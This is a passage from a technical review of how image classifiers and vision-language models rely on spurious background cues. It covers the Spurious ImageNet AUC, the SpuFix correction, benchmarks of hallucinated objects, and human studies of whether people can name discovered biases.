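A generated image may change in several ways at once. For example, a second bed also takes up floor space. The feature may also be legitimate evidence for the label, as in the case where two beds make the classifier shift its probability to "hotel room". More measurements cannot settle whether the evidence is legitimate, because that depends on what the label means.

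A feature may also raise a classifier's confidence in a class without being enough to produce that answer when the true object is absent. Suppose a classifier answers "hummingbird" when the logit for that class reaches 3, and a bird adds 4 to the logit while a feeder adds 1. The feeder makes the classifier more confident when a bird is present, but a feeder without a bird never produces the answer "hummingbird". Relying on the feeder is a bias, though not a harmful one in Neuhaus and colleagues' sense.

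Finally, the test itself can cause the effect. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied a ResNet-50's last layer separately to each region of a photograph of a garden spider. The network labelled the spider correctly and the regions around it "spider web". When Karjauv covered the spider with a plain patch, several web regions switched to "garden spider", as if the network were using the web as evidence of the hidden spider. But when an image editor replaced the spider with intact web, the same regions remained "spider web". Covering the same spot in the edited picture made them switch again, so the patch had caused the change. Karjauv tried this on only one photograph and could not explain the result, but it gives good reason to distrust tests that cover part of a picture.

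### Photographs of the feature alone

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, from unedited photographs. It covers 100 of the 322 spurious features they had found with neural PCA, each belonging to a different class. For each feature, it has 75 photographs that show the feature but not the object, such as flags without flagpoles.

To collect them, the researchers ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages by $\alpha_l$, the amount that the feature's direction adds to the class logit. They kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers assigned it to the class. The four were their robust ResNet-50 and three ordinary networks, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B. Two people then examined the highest-ranked photographs and accepted those that both judged to contain the feature but not the object.

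These photographs are unaltered and don't contain the object, so the feature cannot merely be supporting evidence for it, and the object's label is wrong however useful the feature may be as context. But the classifier has to choose one of its 1,000 classes, and the right answer may not be among them. Partly for this reason, comparing its confidence on these photographs with its confidence on real examples of the class is more informative than counting how often it chooses that class.

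Neuhaus and colleagues make this comparison with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the share of pairs, each consisting of one true image and one feature-only image, in which the true image gets the higher probability for the class. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are true images of class $k$ and $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are feature-only images, then

$$\text{AUC}_k = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[p_k(x_i) > p_k(s_j)\big]$$

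where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not (a tie counts as one half). Suppose a classifier gives "hummingbird" probabilities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3 for three photographs of hummingbirds, and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 for three photographs of feeders.

| Hummingbird photograph | Above feeder at 0.9? | Above feeder at 0.4? | Above feeder at 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
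| 0.8 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.3 | no | no | yes |

Six of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.67. With ImageNet's 50 validation images per class and 75 feature-only photographs, there are 3,750 pairs. A classifier that ignores the feature should score close to 1, and one that cannot tell the two groups apart scores 0.5. The robust ResNet-50 scored only 0.279 on "flagpole", so it was usually more confident about a flag without a pole than about a real flagpole.

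A high AUC can hide many errors, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. If every feeder photograph scored 0.90 and every hummingbird photograph 0.99, the AUC would be 1, but the classifier would still call every feeder a hummingbird. Something similar happened with "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting. A large ConvNeXt network reached an AUC of 0.93 but labelled more than 70% of the handwriting photographs "quill". All 75 photographs of ice hockey without a puck were labelled "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the puck was too small in the training photographs, or missing from them, for the network to have learned it.

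The score can also make a classifier look worse than it is, because some validation images don't show the class they are labelled with. Volkov and colleagues found that 12% of images overall were mislabelled. If a class had that rate, and a perfect classifier ranked the mislabelled images no higher than the feature-only photographs, its AUC would be about 0.94.

### Comparing classifiers

Averaged over the 100 classes, the robust ResNet-50 scores 0.630. In Neuhaus and colleagues' main comparison, the three standard networks trained only on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet score between 0.803 and 0.882. A ResNet-101 in a longer list in the same paper scores 0.748. The features therefore mislead ordinary classifiers too, although much less than the robust network in which the researchers found them.

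Larger training sets help. In the main comparison, networks first trained on ImageNet-21k (the version with about 21,000 classes) or on web images, and then adapted to the 1,000 classes, score between about 0.88 and 0.92. Three types of network have results at every stage of training, and for these, the versions that keep all 21,000 classes do better still.

| Network | Trained on 1,000 classes only | Trained on 21,000, then adapted to 1,000 | Trained on 21,000, not adapted |
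|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

The likely reason is that "bird feeder", "flag" and "eucalyptus" are separate classes in ImageNet-21k. A network trained on it has to learn to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird, and it keeps much of that ability after the feeder class is removed. The benefit is uneven, and after adaptation, classes such as "bakery", "flagpole", "wing" and "pole" can still score as low as 0.5. The type of network matters less than the training data, and transformers have no clear advantage over convolutional networks.

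These scores are not error rates for ordinary use, because the set includes only photographs that had already misled at least two of four classifiers. This selection also puts those four classifiers and their close relatives at a disadvantage. Among the standard networks trained only on 1,000 classes, the original ResNeXt, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt designs score 0.78 to 0.83, while all the others except the ResNet-101 score at least 0.845. Some of the apparent progress between generations may therefore reflect which networks were used to choose the photographs. This matters less for comparisons within each row of the table, where the design stays the same.

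### Removing a feature inside the network

SpuFix, which Neuhaus and colleagues developed as a repair, also works as an experiment. It leaves the photograph alone and changes the calculation. If $R_k$ is the set of directions that people have marked as spurious for class $k$, the corrected logit is

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in R_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

In the toy network, this subtraction changes the prediction for the empty feeder from "hummingbird" to "bee". SpuFix removes only positive contributions, so when a hummingbird is photographed away from a feeder, any reduction in its score from the missing feeder remains. The method can therefore prevent false hummingbird predictions but cannot help the classifier find hummingbirds it misses.

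Subtracting anything from a logit makes the class less likely, so fewer "hummingbird" answers would prove little. The AUC improves only if the logit falls more for photographs showing just the spurious feature than for photographs of the class itself. For the robust ResNet-50, the AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763 on average and improved for 95 of the 100 classes. For "bookshop", whose spurious feature is a storefront, it rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.6 points. Neuhaus and colleagues do not regard all of this drop as a loss, because in classes such as "balance beam" and "puck" the object is often outside the cropped test image, and the network had been giving the correct label without seeing it.

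This test is somewhat circular because the researchers chose the photographs for their high values of $\alpha_l$, and SpuFix subtracts exactly that quantity. They therefore collected ten more photographs for each of three classes without using any network's output to select them.

| Class | Photographs show | Wrong answers before and after SpuFix | Mean probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
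| Hummingbird | Feeders | 6 and 3 | 0.57 and 0.13 |
| Gondola | Buildings by a canal | 8 and 4 | 0.61 and 0.13 |
| Flagpole | US flags | 7 and 0 | 0.70 and 0.05 |

The "before" figures are also the closest thing to an ordinary error rate, and that rate is high, at 21 out of 30. But they cover only the robust network and three classes that the researchers already knew were affected.

To apply SpuFix to another classifier, one has to find the matching direction in its features. Let $\tilde\psi_k(x)$ be the new classifier's weighted features, with average $\bar{\tilde\psi}_k$ over the training images of the class. The matching direction is

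$$b_l \propto \sum_{x}\big(\tilde\psi_k(x)-\bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l(x)$$

where the sum runs over those same images. It is the direction in which the new classifier's features vary most closely with the feeder's contribution in the robust network. This requires no new labels or training. The average AUC rose for all but one of the networks with 1,000 classes on the longer list, but for most of them by less than 0.02. The intervention is therefore strong evidence about the robust network and weaker evidence about the others, whose dependence on the feature may be spread over directions that the match does not capture.

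### Image classifiers since 2025

The newest networks in Neuhaus and colleagues' comparison are from 2023. More recent studies use other tests, mostly on edited pictures. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) painted the objects out of ImageNet's validation photographs and tested a ConvNeXt pretrained on about 22,000 classes on the results. It still often predicted the missing object's class, for classes such as "gondola", "snorkel", "bobsled", "canoe", "bearskin", "volleyball" and "basketball".

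Karjauv covered the objects in the validation photographs with patches and tested five classifiers. In 25% to 38% of the photographs, at least one region of the background still produced the covered object's class. In two of the classifiers, Swin and MaxViT, the rate was at least 96% for "basketball" and "bearskin", the tall fur hat of British guardsmen. Players and courts seem to be enough to produce "basketball", and military uniforms to produce "bearskin". One region out of 49 does not decide the classifier's overall answer, and the garden spider example shows that patches can affect the result. But Fatima and colleagues identified several of the same classes without patches, so these dependences on the background are probably real.

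The same classes also tend to have the worst problems across training methods. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compared a transformer trained on labels with two trained without them, and many of the same ImageNet classes were prone to spurious cues in all three. This fits Neuhaus and colleagues' view that the problems come mainly from the photographs.

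The background matters more when the object is small. Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of photographs, painted over the gaps, and pasted shrunken copies in the centre of either their own background or a random one. When the object filled a quarter of the picture, a ResNet-50 recognised 65.9% of objects on their own backgrounds and 46.6% on random ones. When it filled a sixteenth, accuracy fell from 38.6% to 8.7%. A transformer pretrained on captioned pictures had a similar drop, from 44.8% to 7.2%. A bias that seems minor in typical ImageNet photographs, where the object takes up about half the picture, may therefore become serious when the camera is far from the object.

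In the newest measurements, *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested ten encoders, including the recent DINOv3 and SigLIP2, on finding matching objects in a collection of pictures. For the largest DINOv2 network, accuracy was 88.2% with the full picture and 59.3% with the context removed. None of the ten regained full accuracy until much of the context was restored. This shows that the encoders depend on context, but not that the dependence is a fault, since some of that context may be useful evidence.

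### Models that handle images and text

Several models that answer questions in words make the same kind of mistake, even though they can say that a picture shows only a feeder. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, but with other photographs. The researchers used a language model to list objects that often accompany each class, and an object detector to rank ImageNet photographs by how clearly they showed each of these objects. They then asked the five models whether the class object was visible in the 50 highest-ranked and the 50 lowest-ranked photographs, once using photographs of the class and once using photographs from other classes. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

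| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4 | 91.7 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0 | 83.3 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 90.6 | 72.9 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 93.0 | 77.3 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 | 83.8 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

The cue made false reports about 10 to 26 times as common. Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, did no better here than the older Qwen2-VL, although it made half as many false reports on everyday objects in another collection, COCO. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and larger ones may be less affected.

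The procedure probably exaggerates these gaps. For each class, Hosseini and colleagues reported the cue with the largest gap out of up to 32, and the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too large. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one label, so a picture from another class that shows a flag may well include an unlabelled flagpole, in which case "yes" is the correct answer. The researchers dropped three kinds of object from COCO for this reason but had no similar check for ImageNet.

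In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked more strictly that the object was absent. They searched billions of web pictures for ones in which a model reported an object that a very sensitive detector did not find. To identify systematic errors rather than isolated ones, they then retrieved similar photographs and kept only groups that repeatedly misled the model. For 380 objects, including the 100 from Spurious ImageNet, they found more than 19,000 groups across three models. When people checked 3,800 of the photographs, 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were unclear.

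Two biases from the ImageNet classifiers reappear in these studies almost unchanged. LLaVA reported birds in pictures of feeders, and PaliGemma, a model from Google, reported fireboats in pictures of water cannons. Other errors would be hard to guess, such as PaliGemma's reports of leopards in pictures of beads. ("Leopard beads" exist, but the beads in these pictures had no leopard pattern.)

Most of the photographs that had misled the three original models did not mislead newer ones. Llama 3.2 was wrong on 11% of them and the two versions of Qwen2-VL on 18% and 19%, whereas a model built on the CLIP encoder was wrong on 60%. A tenfold increase in the size of Qwen2-VL's language model made almost no difference. Replacing CLIP with another encoder, SigLIP, lowered the error rate to 43%, but that model also recognised fewer of the objects that were there.

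Augustin and colleagues then assembled a benchmark from 1,341 photographs that had misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2. GPT-4o-mini did best of the four other models they report, but it still wrongly answered "yes" for 23% of the photographs. Because the photographs were selected this way, as in Spurious ImageNet, this is not an everyday error rate.

Warning a model about misleading cues reduces its errors only somewhat. Hosseini and colleagues told three models which cue was the most misleading for each class. Qwen2-VL's false reports in pictures with the cue fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but Llama's only fell from 11.0% to 10.3%. A general instruction to focus on key details and ignore the background made all three models report more absent objects. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, asking GPT-4o to look for spurious features before answering raised its accuracy on misleading pictures from 42.9% to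 58.1%, still far below the 78.6% it reached on ordinary ones. Part of the problem is in the image encoder, which a prompt does not change. When Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on an encoder's features alone, the classifiers had a gap of about 6 points between pictures with and without the cue, similar to that of the full Qwen2-VL model.

Further training has a larger effect. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model named absent objects in 56% to 65% of pictures designed to suggest them. After training to weaken the links between objects and their surroundings, the rate fell to between 12% and 23%. The drop shows that the links contributed to the errors, though the paper does not claim they were the only cause.

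### Scene classifiers

No test comparable to Spurious ImageNet appears to exist for Places365. The closest evidence comes from Bau and colleagues. When they removed the 20 units most important for "ski resort" from a layer of their scene classifier, its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell close to guessing. When they instead removed the layer's other 492 units, that accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, to 77.7%, even though accuracy over all 365 classes dropped to 2.1%.

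The network therefore depends on these few units to recognise ski resorts, and they are almost sufficient on their own. This is stronger evidence that the network uses them than a heat map or a list of typical images. But the experiment used pictures of real ski resorts and of other scenes in general, so it does not show how often the network would label snowy mountains without a resort as a ski resort.

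Spurious attributes seem to be common in scene photographs. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) found at least one in 52% of the images in SUN397, another scene dataset, and in 62% of those in ImageNet. These figures don't measure whether classifiers rely on the attributes.

A version of Spurious ImageNet for scenes would need photographs that show the feature but not the scene, such as snowy mountain villages without ski lifts. Requiring two people to agree, as Neuhaus and colleagues did, could exclude doubtful cases. This would work better for a ski resort, where the equipment is either there or not, than for a conference room with its table removed.

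## Which discovered biases do people recognise when shown them?

A direction in latent space is of little use to a developer if viewers can't name the change it produces or each name a different one. After finding biases in pretrained ImageNet and Places365 classifiers, Li and Xu therefore tested whether people could name them.

### Naming what changes in a series of images

Ten people looked at 40 series of traversal images showing cats, towers, conference rooms and bedrooms. Traversal images are generated pictures that change step by step along one direction in latent space. For each series, the participants named the attribute that changed, in their own words. They named the most noticeable change if they saw several, and could answer "cannot tell" if they could not interpret the series.

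Some series came from Li and Xu's search and the rest from the Hessian penalty, one of the baselines in their controlled tests. Both methods used the same random starting points, and the participants did not know which method produced each series. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the bias and the percentage that were "cannot tell".

| Pictures | Bias | Named it, Li–Xu search | Named it, Hessian penalty | Cannot tell, Li–Xu search | Cannot tell, Hessian penalty |
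|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Shade of fur | 92 | 36 | 0 | 38 |
| Conference room | Layout | 86 | 52 | 12 | 46 |
| Tower | Whether it is the Eiffel Tower | 64 | 20 | 12 | 52 |
| Bedroom | Number of beds | 56 | 24 | 24 | 44 |

The published percentages for cats in the Li–Xu search add up to only 94, so up to 6% of those answers may also have been "cannot tell".

All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests that each is a share of 50 answers, from ten people who saw five series per method and category. These are weaker evidence than answers about 50 different series, because a badly drawn series will confuse most of the people who see it. The 56% for bedrooms could mean that about six in ten viewers named the beds every time, but it could equally mean that nearly everyone understood three clear series and hardly anyone understood the other two.

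Still, the Li–Xu search did better in all four categories, by 32 to 56 points. In the controlled tests with planted biases, the directions it found were no closer to the right answer than random ones would be. The user study shows that the directions found in real classifiers usually produce a change people can describe, though there is no right answer to compare them with.

For conference rooms, the advantage comes entirely from how often people could describe a change at all. Leaving out "cannot tell", 98% of the answers for the Li–Xu search were "layout", as were 96% for the Hessian penalty. "Layout" fits almost any rearrangement of tables and chairs, so two people who gave this answer may have noticed different things, such as a missing table and a new row of chairs.

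### Why fur and layout may have been easier

Participants agreed more often on the shade of fur and the layout of a room than on the number of beds or the identity of a tower. Four categories are too few to show that people generally recognise changes in colour and arrangement more easily than changes in number or identity, and there are at least two other explanations for the difference.

The ranking depends partly on how Li and Xu grouped the free answers. Another 16% of the answers for towers named the Leaning Tower of Pisa, which they counted separately. If these participants were describing the same change from one landmark to another, it was recognised in 80% of the answers, almost as many as for layout. Similarly, 8% of the answers for bedrooms were "layout", which adding a bed also changes.

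The pictures may also have changed more in some categories than in others. In Li and Xu's examples, the class probability fell by an average of 0.53 for cats and 0.48 for conference rooms, but only 0.36 for bedrooms and 0.26 for towers. These averages come from four selected examples per category, and a large change in probability need not mean a large change in the picture. But if the cat and conference-room series did change more visibly, people would have found the attribute easier to name, whatever it was.

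#### Changes in faces

The same study included 40 series of faces, made for classifiers that predict gender. The researchers set the search to avoid age, eyeglasses, pose and smiling, which they already knew about. They adapted the Hessian penalty to avoid the same four attributes by discarding the directions most similar to them. The table shows how often people gave the most common descriptions, again in percent. CelebA and FFHQ are collections of portraits, and CelebA-HQ is a high-quality version of CelebA.

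| Classifier and generator trained on | Li–Xu search | Hessian penalty | Cannot tell, Li–Xu search and Hessian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ and CelebA-HQ | Baldness or hair length 68 | Pose 46 | 12 and 40 |
| FFHQ and FFHQ | Baldness or hair length 52 | Lighting 18 | 28 and 72 |
| CelebA and CelebA-HQ | Age 42, skin tone 36 | Lighting 34, pose 24 | 0 and 6 |
| CelebA and FFHQ | Lighting 50, baldness or hair length 16 | Pose 40, lighting 18 | 6 and 6 |

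In the third row, the most common answer for the Li–Xu search was age, one of the attributes it was meant to avoid. Li and Xu suspect that the direction mixed age with skin tone. They still count this setting as a success because 36% of the answers for their search named skin tone, while 34% of those for the Hessian penalty named lighting, a difference of one answer with about 50 answers per method.

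The face results also show that a change can be easy to name without being a new discovery. In the last row, participants could interpret the series from both methods equally often, but the most common answer for the Hessian penalty was pose, which the researchers already knew about.

### What naming a change leaves open

Li and Xu write that the biases they found in object and scene classifiers "could be hard for human to speculate in advance". This is their own judgement, as they did not ask anyone beforehand what might affect a bedroom or tower classifier. They could have asked a second group to list guesses before seeing any images, then counted how many people mentioned beds or the Eiffel Tower. Beds, at least, seem a fairly obvious guess for a bedroom classifier.

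The study did not measure whether participants considered the changes they named to be faults in the classifier. A participant who answers "number of beds" may think it sensible for a classifier to be less sure that a room with two beds is an ordinary bedroom. The study also left out the bridges with buildings behind them, the bias that looks most like a fault.

Agreement among viewers also doesn't prove that the classifier responded to the change they named. Participants reported only the most noticeable change in each series, which may differ from the one that affected the classifier. If a cat's fur darkens while the background texture shifts slightly, nearly everyone will mention the fur, even if the classifier responded to the background. Li and Xu recognise a version of this problem. They score a direction partly on how well it avoids the class itself because, they write, people cannot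 tell which of two attributes caused the change in the prediction if both change together.

### Fewer features to look at

An auditor who examines internal features has far more to name than one who examines generated images, because a ResNet-50 uses 2,048 features for every class. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) shorten the list before showing it to anyone, by keeping the trained network up to its feature vector and replacing the last layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are exactly zero.

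To find the new weights, they use the elastic net, a standard method in statistics. For classification, it minimises the average loss over the $n$ training images plus a penalty on the weights:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{k,j}\left(\rho\,\lvert w_{kj}\rvert + \frac{1-\rho}{2}\,w_{kj}^2\right)$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between its two parts. The squared part pushes a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so by itself it would leave many small weights. The absolute-value part pushes equally hard on large and small weights, so it reduces a weight to zero unless the feature lowers the loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

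The algorithm alternates between lowering the loss and moving every weight a fixed amount towards zero, setting any weight that would cross zero to exactly zero. The toy network's "hummingbird" weights are 2 for beak and wings, 1.5 for red plastic and 0.5 for foliage. With a fixed amount of 0.6 and the squared part switched off, they would become 1.4, 0.9 and 0. The foliage disappears but the red plastic stays, because a sparse layer removes weak evidence whether or not it is spurious. Sparsity therefore does not remove a strong bias, but it leaves fewer features to check for one.

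Wong and colleagues fitted a series of 100 layers, starting with a penalty so strong that every weight was zero and weakening it step by step. They then chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5% of the best. They tested the method on ImageNet and on Places-10, a set of ten Places365 classes that includes "hotel room", "laundromat" and "volcano". The table gives the accuracy in percent of two ordinary ResNet-50 networks with all their features, with only the ten largest weights per class, and without those ten weights.

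| Images | Last layer | All features | Ten strongest only | Without the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet | Sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Places-10 | Dense | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| Places-10 | Sparse | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |

The dense scene classifier is almost as accurate without its ten strongest features per class as with them. Someone who examined only those ten could explain its accuracy and still overlook much duplicate evidence, some of which might be spurious. With the sparse layer, the ten strongest features account for all of the accuracy, and without them the network does no better than guessing. The sparse layer lowers accuracy by about 6 points on Places-10 and 2 on ImageNet.

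#### Predicting the classifier's choice

Wong and colleagues tested whether people understand a sparse layer better by asking workers on Mechanical Turk to predict a classifier's behaviour. Each task showed drawings of five randomly chosen features that the layer used for one class, together with their weights, but did not name the class. As in Neuhaus and colleagues' work, the drawings came from an adversarially robust network. Workers chose which of three photographs best matched the drawings, and a choice counted as correct if the classifier gave that photograph the highest probability for the class.

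Across 1,000 tasks for each layer, workers chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They were not told the class, so they could not have relied on their own idea of it. When the correct photograph showed an object from a different class, the classifier's high score was probably a mistake, but workers still chose that photograph 57.3% of the time with the sparse layer.

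Some of the difference comes from the number of features. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class in this test, so five drawings covered a good part of its evidence, while the dense layer spread its evidence over many more features. The result shows that people can follow a classifier with few features, but not that the features themselves are easier to understand.

### Object or surroundings?

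In another task, Wong and colleagues asked workers to name a pattern and judge where it belonged. The pictures that activate a feature most within one class usually have a lot in common, so a worker who saw only hummingbirds could not tell whether the feature responded to the bird, the feeder or the blurred garden. The researchers therefore chose pairs of classes, such as marimbas and ice lollies, that shared a feature with a substantial weight for both. Each task showed the class names and the three pictures from each class that activated the feature most.

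Workers first said whether all six pictures shared a prominent pattern and how confident they were. If they saw one, they described it in a few words and marked, for each class, whether it was part of the object or the surroundings. Five workers did each task, and their answers were combined in a vote weighted by confidence. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of classes for the sparse layer and 1,000 for the dense one, this time with an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

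Workers identified a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense layer, but marked a smaller proportion of these patterns as spurious, meaning part of the surroundings. One possible reason is that the elastic net tends to drop weak features, and Singla and Feizi found that spurious features were more common further down their ranking.

For the sparse layer, workers most often named colours and shapes. A colour usually belongs to the object, so workers would not mark it as spurious. Wong and colleagues chose to ask whether a pattern belongs to the object because people can judge this easily. But this criterion misses biases such as the shade of a cat's fur, which Li and Xu's participants could name almost every time. The similar question in Singla and Feizi's study misses them too.

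The workers did find some clear context biases, such as a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". Wong and colleagues then pasted fences and water into photographs of other objects. The classifier with the sparse layer consistently changed its prediction to "ballplayer" or "snorkel", whereas the original classifier did so only sometimes. These are hand-made examples, but they show why a bias found with a sparse layer needs checking in the original network, which uses the same features but weights them differently.

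All of these workers judged ImageNet classifiers. For Places-10, Wong and colleagues report accuracy and show visualisations of features, but no worker named a pattern or judged whether it belonged to the scene.

#### Recognising the cause of a mistake

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people can see what misled a classifier in a particular photograph. For a photograph $x$ labelled $l$ that the classifier assigned to class $p$, they measured how much feature $j$ favoured the wrong answer:

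$$\gamma_j = (w_{pj} - w_{lj})\,\phi_j(x)$$

Suppose the toy network mistakes a bee on a feeder for a hummingbird. If the red plastic feature has a value of 2, and its weights are 1.5 for "hummingbird" and 0.5 for "bee", it adds 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 2 to the hummingbird's lead. In a robust network with a sparse layer, setting the single most misleading feature to zero corrected 26% of the mistakes, or 5,673 photographs.

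Workers saw 1,330 of these photographs without class names, each beside drawings of two features. One was the feature that most favoured the correct class, and the other was either the misleading feature or, as a control, one picked at random.

| Second drawing | Workers said it matched the photograph | Workers said it was the better match of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading feature | 70.7% | 60.1% |
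| Random feature | 16.6% | 10.6% |

The misleading pattern was therefore usually visible to people, and they often found it more prominent than the evidence for the correct class. In one example, the pattern was a red tip that the classifier associated with maracas. A visible pattern is not always a bias, however, because many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. In these, the "misleading" feature may have responded to a second object that is in the photograph.

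### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have used larger groups and better controls, but most of them test something other than whether people can name a bias.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) combines a search through generated images with a search for words. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, an image generator draws what the sentence describes, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's input until the pictures strongly activate a chosen class or feature. A second model then describes the pictures and writes a report on the classifier's likely biases. The method needs no photographs, and its prompts are readable because it works with ordinary words from the start.

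For features from Salient ImageNet, 100 workers on Mechanical Turk compared pictures generated by DEXTER and an earlier method, DiffExplainer, with photographs on which a heat map marked the region that activated the feature. They judged whether the pictures resembled the photographs in shape, texture or colour, in meaning or context, or not at all. Workers chose meaning or context more often for DEXTER, and shape, texture or colour more often for DiffExplainer. They also answered "none" less often for DEXTER. The differences were statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.032).

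This suggests that the most helpful kind of picture depends on the bias. Pictures like DEXTER's might help people recognise a feeder or a beach, and pictures like DiffExplainer's might help them recognise the shade of a cat's fur. But the workers judged only resemblance, so the study does not show that they could have named the feature.

#### Judging whether something is a fault

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes closer to asking people about faults. It concerns classifiers designed to explain their answers through recognisable concepts. Participants first read about shortcut learning, with the example of a network that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. For one classifier, they saw the ten image patches that best represented each concept and marked the concepts that did not focus on the right object. For another, whose concepts were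 words, they marked the words that seemed irrelevant to the prediction. The researchers had added some possibly spurious words to the list.

These participants knew they were looking for shortcuts and roughly what a shortcut looks like, whereas Li and Xu's participants only described a change. The instruction for the image patches again defines a fault by its location.

In *HiBug2* (2025), four specialists in machine learning and computer vision compared HiBug2 with its predecessor on a classifier of bear species. Both methods find error slices, which are groups of similar pictures on which a classifier does badly. All four specialists preferred HiBug2 on every criterion: how coherent the groups were, how many kinds of failure they covered, how much insight they gave, and what the method was like to use. If each specialist had chosen at random, all four would have preferred HiBug2 on a given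 criterion one time in sixteen.

The criterion for insight is poorly suited to unknown biases because it includes whether a group's attributes match the failures that participants expected. A method could therefore score well by confirming what specialists already believed, while a surprising bias might score badly because nobody had thought of it.

#### Naming concepts

Three other studies examine concepts, the patterns that a network has learned to represent. To interpret a concept, people must name what a set of pictures has in common, as they must when interpreting a bias. Not every concept is a bias, however, since "wheel" may be good evidence for a car.

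*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a study in which 72 people, most in their twenties, each answered 18 questions. They named the concept behind a set of images, chose another image that belonged to it, and picked out an intruder from a different concept. The intruder question has a right answer, so it can show whether people have grasped a concept even when they describe it in different words. A similar test with Li and Xu's conference rooms could show whether people who answered "layout" had noticed the same change.

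In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), a program names the concepts and people judge the names. For each concept found in ImageNet, the researchers train a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors to recognise pictures that contain it. They then feed this classifier the CLIP vectors of 20,000 common English words and choose the word with the highest score. The program always returns a word, so it has no equivalent of "cannot tell". A single word may be enough for "graffiti", but it could hardly express that a bedroom has two beds instead of one.

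The largest of these studies, in *CFM* (2026), checks how readily people see patterns that are not there. Mechanical Turk workers rated the consistency of each concept's images on a five-point scale. The researchers mixed 92 controls in with 908 real concepts. Each control consisted of five images and highlighted regions drawn at random from different concepts. Li and Xu's study has no such control, because the Hessian penalty also looks for meaningful directions. Image series made along random directions would have shown how often people answer "layout" when a conference room changes in any way.

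Workers in the CFM study tended to find concepts that appear in many images less consistent than rarer, more specific ones. The researchers had expected this because a general concept covers more varied pictures and is often more abstract. A bias towards a certain arrangement of furniture may be equally hard to recognise in a handful of photographs of different rooms, even though most of Li and Xu's participants could name it when they watched a single room change.

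## Do explanations help people notice a bias they were not told about?

Li and Xu's participants looked at pictures in which a search had already isolated the bias. Someone who downloads a trained classifier has no such pictures and is more likely to use a general explanation tool, such as a program that draws heat maps. Explanations produced for a network that has already been trained are called post hoc. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such tools reveal a bias to people who don't know what to look for.

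### Networks with a planted flaw

Adebayo and colleagues planted biases in the training data so that they knew in advance which bias there was to find. They added a signal to the training images of a single class: a small text tag like those on hospital X-rays, vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. The networks learned to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, or distinguish ten dog breeds.

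The researchers then checked that each network relied on its signal. They added the signal to images that the network did not assign to the chosen class, and counted how often the network's prediction switched to that class. A network counted as flawed if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if less than 10% switched for every signal and class. The planted signals are harmful in Neuhaus and colleagues' sense, because they trigger the class when the object is absent.

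### Three kinds of explanation

Four gradient-based methods produced the attribution maps. The gradient measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad, one of the four, averages the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of an image.

Concept scores require a person to choose a concept, such as "wrist" or "floppy ears", and collect images that show it. A method called TCAV then trains a simple classifier to separate these images from others by the network's internal activations, $h$. The classifier's weights form a direction $v_c$, and the sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $c$ in image $x$ is

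$$S_{kc}(x) = \nabla_h f_k(x)\cdot v_c$$

A positive value means that a small step towards the concept raises the logit of the class.

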